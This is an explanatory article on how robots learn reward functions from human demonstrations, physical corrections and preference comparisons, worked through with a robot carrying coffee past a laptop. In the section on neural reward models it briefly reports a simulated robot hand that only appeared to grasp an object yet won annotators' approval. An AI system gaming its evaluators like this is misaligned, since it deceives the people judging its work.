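# How People Tell Robots What Matters in a Task, and the Limits of Human Feedback

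## What it means for a robot to learn what matters

In robotics, reward learning is the study of how a robot can infer what people want from a task by observing what they do, choose or write. Much of the literature uses the same example, a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person who asked for the coffee also wants the cup kept upright and well away from the laptop, but probably mentioned neither. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, call people the ultimate evaluators of a robot's performance, meaning that people's judgement decides whether the robot's behaviour counts as good. The robot has to find out which aspects of the task that judgement depends on.

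### States, features and weights

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example of a robot arm bringing a coffee mug down from a cabinet. In the paper, the arm's *state* at any moment is the positions and velocities of its joints, which amounts to fourteen numbers for an arm with seven joints. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the robot passes through in one attempt at a task. People don't judge a coffee delivery by the position and velocity of each joint.

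People judge by *features*, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) defines as "measurable properties of the environment". *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines three for a robot that moves cups from a shelf to a table. Efficiency is the sum of squared velocities along the trajectory. The table feature sums the distance to the table at every step. The laptop feature sums how far the cup intrudes into a sphere around the laptop at every step. It is zero outside the sphere, so whoever picks the radius decides in advance how far from the laptop is far enough.

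A *weight* sets how much a feature counts, and in which direction. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the *reward*. In the notation of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*:

$$R(\tau) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau) = \theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) is the list of its feature values summed over its states, and θ is the list of weights. The whole rule is called a *reward function*. Losey and colleagues assume that only the person knows θ, and they allow it to differ between users, tasks and days.

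The weighted sum is a convenience, and some researchers do without it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, for example, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train a six-layer neural network to output the reward without a hand-written list of features. Researchers use the word *representation* for the set of features through which a person or robot sees a task, whether those features are listed explicitly or implicit in a network.

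For example, a robot bringing coffee could take path A, which is short and passes close to the laptop, or path B, which takes a detour. The weights used to compare them are those of the person waiting for the coffee.

| | Weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | −1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Tilt of the cup | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Closeness to the laptop | −4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Reward** | | **−4.4** | **−2.3** |

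The sum is −1.0 − 0.2 − 3.2 = −4.4 for path A and −1.3 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −2.3 for path B. Both rewards are negative because the person wants all three features low. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and B's is higher by 2.1.

### Wrong weights and missing features

A robot can fail this person in two ways that produce the same behavior. If it has all three features but its laptop weight is set to −0.4, it scores A at −1.52 and B at −1.58, so it takes A. If it lacks the laptop feature, it scores A at −1.2 and B at −1.5, so it again takes A and carries the coffee just as close to the laptop.

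The difference appears when the person says they would have preferred B. Compared with A, path B is 0.3 longer, 0.6 less close to the laptop and equal in tilt. A robot that has the laptop feature can account for the objection by raising the laptop penalty to more than half the length penalty, and it then takes B. For a robot without that feature, the two paths differ only in length, so it can conclude either that the person likes long paths or that the person made a mistake. If it concludes that the person likes long paths, it will put a positive weight on length and make needless detours on every table, even when there is no laptop. More answers of the same kind will reinforce the wrong conclusion.

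A robot has to learn both which features matter and how much each one matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* uses Φ for the features and θ for their weights. Its method alternates between revising the features with the weights fixed and revising the weights with the features fixed. A mismatch between the features the robot uses and those the person cares about is called *representation misalignment*.

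To compare failures across tasks, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a *normalised reward*. It takes the true reward of the learned behaviour, meaning its reward under the person's own features and weights, and rescales it:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst available behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. If A and B were the only two paths, both faulty robots would score 0, even though each picked the path it rated higher.

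### The noisily rational model

To get from behaviour to weights, a robot needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, assumed that people act optimally. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how the field soon moved to a looser assumption, the *noisily rational model*: people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the reward. For a choice between two paths the model is

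$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{B})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{A})} + e^{\beta R(\text{B})}}$$

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably choices follow reward. With β = 1, the person in the example picks B, the path they prefer, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.1)), or about 89%. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick either path, and at β = 3 they pick B 99.8% of the time.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the exponential formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They fix the amount of reward a person gives up, on average, compared with always choosing the best option. Many patterns of choice fit that average, so they use the most random one, the one with maximum entropy, to avoid assuming anything more about the person. The exponential formula describes that pattern, and each average loss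 corresponds to one value of β. In the coffee example, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of about 0.23, from an 11% chance of giving up 2.1.

The derivation justifies the formula as a modest guess, but it isn't evidence that people actually err in this pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out a more serious problem, which is that a person would need a perfect estimate of the reward to follow the formula perfectly. That is an odd requirement for a model of limited rationality. The model is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning from people's preferences between AI models' outputs, describes it as the standard account of human choice and notes that researchers usually hold β fixed.

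The robot uses the model to infer the weights from the person's choice. Suppose it knows every weight except the laptop's, which it considers equally likely to be −4 or 0. The person picks B. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.89 if the weight is −4 and 0.43 if it is 0, so by Bayes' rule the robot's confidence that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 68%. If the person had picked A by mistake, it would have fallen to 16%. If the robot had assumed β = 3, the same mistake would have lowered its confidence to about 0.3%.

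Ghosal and colleagues found this asymmetry in simulated grid worlds in 2022, where overestimating people's rationality did more damage than underestimating it. They recommend estimating β for each kind of feedback by first asking people to give feedback on a reward function the robot already knows. Merker and colleagues have since given every feature its own β, because a person may watch the tilt of the cup closely and the laptop hardly at all.

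Bobu and colleagues (2020) give a reason for caution about reading β as a fact about a person. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so behaviour fixes only the product of β and the overall size of the weights. Comparisons of β make sense only once the weights have a fixed scale.

### One formula for showing, choosing and writing

A *preference*, a person's answer to which of two or more behaviours is better, is plainly a choice. A *demonstration*, a trajectory the person produces to show how the task should go, does not look like one. Jeon and colleagues propose to treat it as one anyway, along with most other things people do to instruct a robot. They ask for two ingredients. The first is the set of options C from which the person chose, perhaps without thinking of it as a set. The second is a *grounding function* ψ that translates each option into a trajectory,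 since the reward of a shove or a sentence is undefined until someone works out what the robot would do in response. The probability that the person chooses option c* is then

$$P(c^* \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}$$

If an option corresponds to several possible trajectories, their average reward replaces R. Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that fits this model a *reward-rational choice*.

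For a preference between A and B, the set of options contains two paths, the grounding function leaves them unchanged, and we get the two-path formula given earlier. For a demonstration, the set is every trajectory the person could have shown. A *correction* is a change the person makes to what the robot is doing. When the correction is a push, the options are all the ways the person could have displaced the arm, and the grounding function bends the robot's planned trajectory smoothly through the new position. Using the off switch can also be treated as a choice between the original plan and a trajectory that stops halfway.

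A robot can better understand a spoken instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water," but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said something else, so the robot can infer that they did not want that.

A *specification* is a written statement of the task, such as a reward function, a logical formula or a rule. Jeon and colleagues treat a written reward function as a choice from all the reward functions the designer might have written, and interpret each option by the behaviour it produces in the environments the designer tested. An engineer might test on a bare table and write down −1 for length, −2 for tilt and nothing about laptops. Adding −4 for closeness to a laptop would not change how the robot moves on that table. A robot that takes the specification literally treats laptops as harmless,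 while one that treats it as a choice remains uncertain about them and can act cautiously when one turns up.

The common formula can also show how much a piece of feedback reveals. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets β grow without limit, so that the person never errs and every choice becomes an inequality in which the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as the rejected one. Choosing B over A then establishes that the laptop penalty is at least half the length penalty, but reveals nothing about tilt, because the two paths tilt the cup equally. A demonstration of B yields an inequality for every alternative path, including the ones that would have spilled the coffee. Accordingly, when Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the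 most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them the most, since they can rank any trajectory against any other. Ghosal and colleagues had found that the more informative kind of feedback also depends on the person, with comparisons giving the robot more information than demonstrations at low values of β.

These results are about simulated people who behave as the model assumes, or idealised people who never make mistakes. The broadest test of mixed feedback also used simulated feedback. Metz and colleagues generated six kinds of feedback from a known reward and trained neural networks on each. Every kind was usable, but in some of the ten environments the resulting behaviour was much worse than that achieved by training on the true reward.

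With real people, the weak point is the set of options, which the robot has to guess unless the person is making an explicit comparison. Sometimes the set is too large. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) criticizes the formula for demonstrations because it requires a sum over a huge and possibly infinite set. Researchers approximate instead. In their 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 sampled trajectories to represent all possible ones, and their only justification was that this worked.

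It is more worrying when the robot is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a person guides the arm along path A, which passes near a laptop, because they cannot reach far enough to show path B. A robot that counts B among the options will infer that they do not mind coffee near the laptop. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied such mismatches and found that the harm they do varies widely, from severe to, on average, none. Even when the robot has the right set of options, the reason for a choice can be unclear. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person might have intended any of these.

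The formula puts different kinds of feedback on one scale but does not settle which kind people should give. One view is that people should show the robot what to do through demonstrations and corrections. A second is that they should choose between behaviours and perhaps say why, and a third is that they should write the task down. A fourth is that they should teach the robot the relevant features before it learns the task. The four views differ on whether people convey everything they care about, whether they can see what they are judging, what it means when their judgements are inconsistent, and whether those judgements still hold where the robot is used.

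## Showing the robot through demonstrations and corrections

People can often do a task well without being able to explain what doing it well involves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently specify how much each factor should count. In their experience, engineers adjusted a reward function by hand until the robot behaved as they wanted, whereas an adult teaching a teenager to drive simply demonstrates how to do it.

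A demonstration also covers every feature at once. Someone who carries the coffee past the laptop shows the robot an acceptable path length, tilt and distance from the laptop, without having to think of any of these as a feature.

### Matching feature totals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and the robot searches for a *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from observed behaviour.

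Abbeel and Ng's method rests on a simple fact about weighted sums. If two policies produce the same feature totals on average, they earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The average totals of a policy π are its *feature expectations*:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. Suppose the robot finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's totals, μ_E. Then for any list of weights θ of length at most 1,

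$$|\theta \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta \cdot \mu_E| \le \|\theta\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

So the robot can do nearly as well as the person, by the person's own standards, without knowing what those standards are. The algorithm for finding such a policy has five steps:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate μ_E.
2. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
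4. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its totals, and return to step 3.

In the coffee example, suppose the person demonstrates path B and the robot starts with path A. B is 0.3 longer than A and scores 0.6 lower on closeness to the laptop, so the weights with the widest margin are +0.45 for length, 0 for tilt and −0.89 for closeness. The robot takes B under those weights, and the algorithm stops. The behaviour is right, but the positive weight on length is wrong, because the person does not like long paths. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the true reward, because the guarantee depends only on matching the totals.

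They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. The number grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it is large even when there are few features. With three features and a discount factor γ of 0.9, about 2,900 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% probability, that the robot's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a tenth of the largest possible total. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

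The algorithm produces a collection of policies, and sometimes no single one matches the demonstrator. The designer can then inspect them and choose one, or the robot can pick one at random before each attempt so that its totals match the demonstrator's on average. For example, if a person always keeps a moderate distance from the laptop, the robot could match them by going far around it on some trips and passing close to it on others. A weighted sum scores both behaviors equally, but the laptop's owner might prefer that the robot always keep a moderate distance.

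### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem that many mixtures of behaviour have the same totals. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations, they choose the most random one, which gives the noisily rational model with β = 1, applied to whole paths:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau')}$$

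The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of the probability of one demonstration is θ · φ(τ) − log Z(θ). Differentiating the first term with respect to the weights gives the feature totals of the demonstration. Differentiating log Z gives the average totals over all paths, each counted by its probability under the current weights. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

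$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{\phi} - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\, \phi(\tau)$$

where φ̃ stands for the average totals in the demonstrations. The robot compares what the person did with what it would have expected them to do, and shifts each weight by the difference. When the two agree, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

For example, suppose a person takes path B on nine of ten trips, and the trips' average closeness to the laptop is 0.26. A robot with the right weights for length and tilt but a laptop weight of 0 predicts B 43% of the time, which makes the expected closeness 0.54. The gradient for the laptop weight is 0.26 − 0.54 = −0.28, so the robot starts to penalise closeness. The person's trips were also longer than expected, which makes the gradient for length +0.14, so the robot relaxes its length penalty. It keeps adjusting both weights until it predicts B nine times in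 ten.

Summing over all paths takes the most computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by using two passes over the states. A backward pass from the possible end states gives the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass from the start then gives how often the person is expected to visit each state, which is enough to compute the gradient. If actions have predictable outcomes, the likelihood also has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

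Their test in 2008 used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On the other 7,403 trips, the route the model considered most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The next best method, an inverse reinforcement learning method that models each turn separately, gave 77.7%.

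The advantage over that model is small, and an example shows the reason for it. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas one that assigns them to whole routes gives each route a third.

### Why not just copy the person?

In *imitation learning*, a robot skips the reward and learns directly which action the person takes in each state. One of Abbeel and Ng's baselines is a simple version that repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert act, and acts at random everywhere else. They also point out that a car cannot follow an expert's trajectory down a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

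As Bobu and colleagues describe the trade-off, imitation needs no model of how people make choices, but it reproduces people's faults along with their skill and copes badly with situations that the demonstrations did not cover. In the coffee example, an imitator would carry the cup close past the laptop on one trip in ten, because the person did. A robot that had learned a suitable reward would treat that trip as a mistake and take path B every time. (Whether people want a car that drives as they do is a separate question.)

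Reward learning is more likely than imitation to work in new situations because it tries to capture why the behaviour was good. But it needs large amounts of data and an assumption about how people make mistakes. Representation misalignment remains a problem for both approaches, since an imitator can copy the wrong aspect of a movement and a reward learner can put weight on it.

### Learning from a push

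Demonstrating a whole task with a robot arm takes effort, and the robot may already be doing much of the task well. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a factory worker who outlines the task of attaching a chair leg by guiding the arm through it. The worker then notices that the arm holds the leg at the wrong angle and refines that part of the task by correcting only the angle.

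Traditionally, robots treated a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, the standard method, an arm yields to the push like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Someone who wants the mug lower has to keep pushing until it reaches the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that people push on purpose, so a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong weights.

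Their robot can't observe what the person wants, only a force at one moment. It first works out an *intended trajectory* by spreading the displacement smoothly along its planned path, with the two ends held in place. Then it compares the feature totals of the intended trajectory, τ_H, with those of its own plan, τ_R, and updates the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\tau_H) - \phi(\tau_R)\big)$$

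The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Like Ziebart and colleagues' gradient, the rule subtracts the robot's totals from the person's, but it uses a single planned path instead of the average over all paths, which makes it fast enough to run during the task. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues.

The push changes the weights, so it also affects parts of the task that the person has not touched. A robot pushed away from one obstacle also keeps its distance from the next. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot carrying coffee learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more.

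Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm with seven joints. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it with as little pushing as possible. Compared with impedance control, learning reduced the force participants used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the robot's path. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

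The study shows that people can convey a goal by pushing the robot, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the goal and showed it to the participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot had only two features to consider in each task, and the measure of error covered only the one that needed fixing, so a push that corrected the cup's height but disturbed something else would have counted as a success.

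### One push, several features

An arm with seven joints is awkward to move precisely. Suppose someone pushing it from path A towards path B also tips the cup. Length rises by 0.3, tilt rises by 0.2 and closeness to the laptop falls by 0.6. With α = 1, the robot's weights change as follows.

| | Before the push | All features updated | One feature updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | −1 | −0.7 | −1 |
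| Tilt of the cup | −2 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Closeness to the laptop | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Either update makes the robot prefer path B. But the robot that updates everything also learns to treat tilting as less important, and the person will have to correct that later.

In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed the update in the last column, which assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, though they can correct a different one at the next. The robot picks the feature that the push changed most and ignores the rest. The researchers first normalised the features, because comparing the changes makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

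In simulation, the benefit of updating only one feature depended on the person's errors. Losey and colleagues found no difference between the two rules when the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident, the robot that updated every feature needed correcting at 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature.

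Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm, knowing which one they were using. In one task the arm carried the cup too high. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the learned weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the single-feature rule protected the cup's angle, as intended, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Some pushes meant to lower the cup may have changed its angle more than its height, in which case the rule would have discarded the height correction.

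In both tasks, the single-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they did not push for less time or with less force, and the rule had no overall effect on the quality of the path the arm followed. The evidence therefore suggests that the rule improves what the robot learns, mainly when several things are wrong at once.

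Other researchers have questioned different parts of the update. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the assumption that each push is independent, since people often make a series of connected corrections. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) has the robot learn less from a push that would be a poor way to achieve any goal the robot can represent, which reduced unintended learning in an in-person study. Mehta and Losey use no predefined features. They generate slightly altered versions of the person's trajectory and train a neural network to score the original higher.

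### Editing the scene instead

Even a perfect push can be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, pulling the arm away from one also pulls it away from the other, and updating a single feature doesn't help when both distances change by the same amount. Shek (2022), in *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, proposed interpreting each push in relation to specific objects, but the robot must still work out which object the person meant.

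Ngui and colleagues have since proposed that people edit the scene instead. Their method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person moves objects around until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop away, the arm's speed, posture, path length and distance from the cup stay the same, so the edit must be about the laptop. People can also express preferences that they can't convey by pushing the arm, such as how far apart a cup and a laptop should be when both are standing on the table.

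FERRET uses these edits to learn a feature. The person moves the arm or an object to create *traces*, which are sequences that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. A neural network then learns to output values that decrease along each trace. Ngui and colleagues tried two designs. A *relational model* receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, along with its type and attributes, such as whether it is open or hot. A *graph model* infers the relations itself. They compared both with an earlier method that also learns from traces but has less information about the scene.

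When a laptop was the only object on the table, all the models learned to avoid it from traces made by moving the arm. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, none of the models could identify from such traces which object mattered, and they learned to avoid the area where both had been. When the traces were made by moving the laptop instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models avoided too wide an area, and the earlier method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

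A third test required the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph models did best at treating a closed cup as needing no special care. But the traces in that test came from moving the arm, so the result supports the network design, not scene editing.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether ordinary people would edit a scene as cleanly, moving only the object that bothers them. FERRET does not yet learn how much a feature should count, and people still have to move the arm to show a preference about its speed or posture.

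### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Supporters of learning from demonstrations accept that behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. If the robot assumes that the person acts optimally, setting every weight to zero explains any demonstration, because every path is then equally good.

Under the maximum-entropy model, zero weights would predict an even split, so they can't explain a person who took path B nine times in ten. Many other weights can, and each row below gives a set that predicts B exactly 90% of the time. The last column shows how often a person with those weights would choose a path of length 1.3 over one of length 1.0 on a table with no laptop.

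| Weight on length | Weight on closeness | Path B, with the laptop | Longer path, no laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.16 | 90% | 43% |
| 0 | −3.66 | 90% | 50% |
| +0.66 | −3.33 | 90% | 55% |
| +7.32 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The first row is close to the truth. Following the gradient takes a robot that starts with the correct length weight and no laptop weight to the third row, so learning from accurate data has made its length weight worse. The last row describes someone who likes long paths. All four rows match the person's feature totals equally well on the original table, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only that match.

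More varied demonstrations narrow the range of possible reward functions. For example, a few trips by the short path across an empty table would be strong evidence against the reward function in the last row. But the robot can reject a reward function only after seeing a demonstration in a situation where that function predicts different behavior, and the person does not know which reward functions the robot is still considering.

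## Choosing between behaviours, and saying why

A person who demonstrates a task has to guess what information the robot still lacks. The robot can instead show the person two paths that its remaining candidate reward functions rank differently, and the person can choose between them without moving the arm.

Many people can recognise a good movement that they couldn't produce. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) attributes the difficulty of giving good demonstrations to robots with many joints, uncertainty about the surroundings, and people's biases about how a robot should act. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite their earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one. Even a flawless demonstration by those drivers would have taught the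 car the wrong style.

People can say which of two deliveries was better without using a scale, and with little more effort than it takes to watch both. Asking them to score each behaviour would also avoid demonstrations, but *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) argues that people cannot reliably assign a value to a robot's action.

### Choosing the next question

For a choice between two paths, the noisily rational model is the same as the *Bradley-Terry model* from statistics. With β = 1, it depends only on the difference in reward:

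$$P(\text{B over A} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\text{B}) - R(\text{A}))}}$$

The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for every set of weights θ it considers possible. After asking question Q and hearing answer q, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$P(\theta \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

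Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so robots usually pick one question at a time. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had the robot pick the question whose answer should remove the most probability from its belief before rescaling, a criterion called *volume removal*. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that a question comparing a path with itself maximizes this criterion, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. Whatever the weights are, each answer has a probability of 50%, so either one removes half of the belief, and rescaling then restores the original belief.

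They proposed choosing questions by expected *information gain* instead:

$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - E_\theta\big[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

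Suppose again that the robot considers laptop weights of −4 and 0 equally likely. It can show path A twice, ask about A and B, or ask about two more extreme paths, C and D. Path C goes straight over the laptop, with a length of 1.0 and a closeness of 1.5. Path D goes all the way round the room, with a length of 4.0 and a closeness of 0. All four paths have the same tilt.

| Question | Picks second path if weight is −4 | Picks second path if weight is 0 | Volume removed | Information gain |
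|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or A | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 bits |
| A or B | 89% | 43% | 0.45 | 0.93 − 0.74 = 0.19 bits |
| C or D | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits |

Volume removal scores the pointless question as high as the best one and puts the reasonable question last. With information gain, the robot asks the person to choose between C and D. If the person picks D, the robot's confidence that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 95%. Picking B over A would have raised it only to 68%.

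Bıyık and colleagues also describe how a question can be hard to answer even when the two paths differ. A robot programmed to halve its uncertainty about speed might ask whether the person would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They tested both criteria with 15 people in driving and throwing simulations and 12 people with a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistency, so the answers may have been more consistent than those a robot would get in someone's kitchen.

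Two additions make the questioning less tiresome. Allowing the answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. The robot can also account for the burden of each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when no remaining question is worth that burden.

Choosing one question at a time has less theoretical support than it first seemed to have. The 2019 paper claimed that the resulting series would be nearly as informative as the best possible one. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdrew that claim in a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, because the mathematical property behind it does not extend to questions chosen based on earlier answers. The computation is also slow. People in one of their experiments waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained. Batch methods save time by selecting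 several questions at once, but they ask some that earlier answers would have made unnecessary.

### Learning the reward with a neural network

All of this assumes a short list of features and a weight for each. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trace the alternative to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An annotator sees two short segments of behaviour and picks one. A neural network r assigns a reward to what it observes, and training adjusts the network to make the annotator's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

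$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns a high reward from the network. People don't have to list the features, so they can't forget one, but the network can still learn the wrong ones. It also learns only from what the annotators could see. In early experiments, they approved of a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

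This flexibility requires more data. In 2020 Bıyık and colleagues considered such methods impractical for physical robots and kept the weighted sum. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık (2020) took a middle course by replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The robot used that uncertainty to choose its questions.

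### What a bare choice leaves out

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely sets of weights takes about ten bits, so it requires at least ten answers, or about fourteen if every question is as informative as C or D. A demonstration can carry much more than one bit because it is a choice among a huge number of trajectories.

A choice also doesn't show which feature led to it. The section on demonstrations described two people who would each take path B nine times in ten. One has a weight of −1 on length and −4.16 on closeness to the laptop. The other likes long paths, with a weight of +7.32 on length, and doesn't care about the laptop. The robot can't tell them apart by asking them to choose between A and B, however often it asks. It could ask about an empty table, but the person already knows the reason for their choice and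 could just say it.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues follow each comparison with a second question, which asks what feature did most to decide the choice. The person picks from the features in the robot's reward function. The model treats this answer as another noisily rational choice, in which a feature is more likely to be named the more it contributes to the difference in reward:

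$$P(f \mid \theta, Q) = \frac{e^{\beta' |\theta_f \Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta' |\theta_i \Delta_i|}}$$

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f, and β′ is a separate rationality parameter for this question. (In their main formula, Basu and colleagues take the absolute value of Δ_f alone, which would make a heavily penalised feature the least likely answer. The version above is the one they use when estimating β′ from people's answers.)

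With β′ = 1, the person who wants to protect the laptop names it 84% of the time when comparing A and B, while the person who likes long paths names it 9% of the time. If the robot starts with both explanations equally likely, a single answer of "the laptop" raises the probability that the person wants to protect it to 90%.

Because the model treats the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed, someone who picks the wrong path by mistake can still help by naming the right feature. In simulated driving with seven features and up to 40 questions, adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, both when the simulated people never erred and when they made mistakes at a realistic rate. In a pilot study with a few real people, choices between trajectories were, unexpectedly, also more reliable when a feature question came with them, with an estimated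 β of 5.65 compared with 1.6 for comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues suspect this was because their algorithm tended to pick pairs that differed in only a few features.

Letting simulated people skip the feature question when they were unsure also helped. In a test with one true reward function, the probability the robot assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot also accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and suggest that volume removal, their method for selecting questions, may work poorly with such a model.

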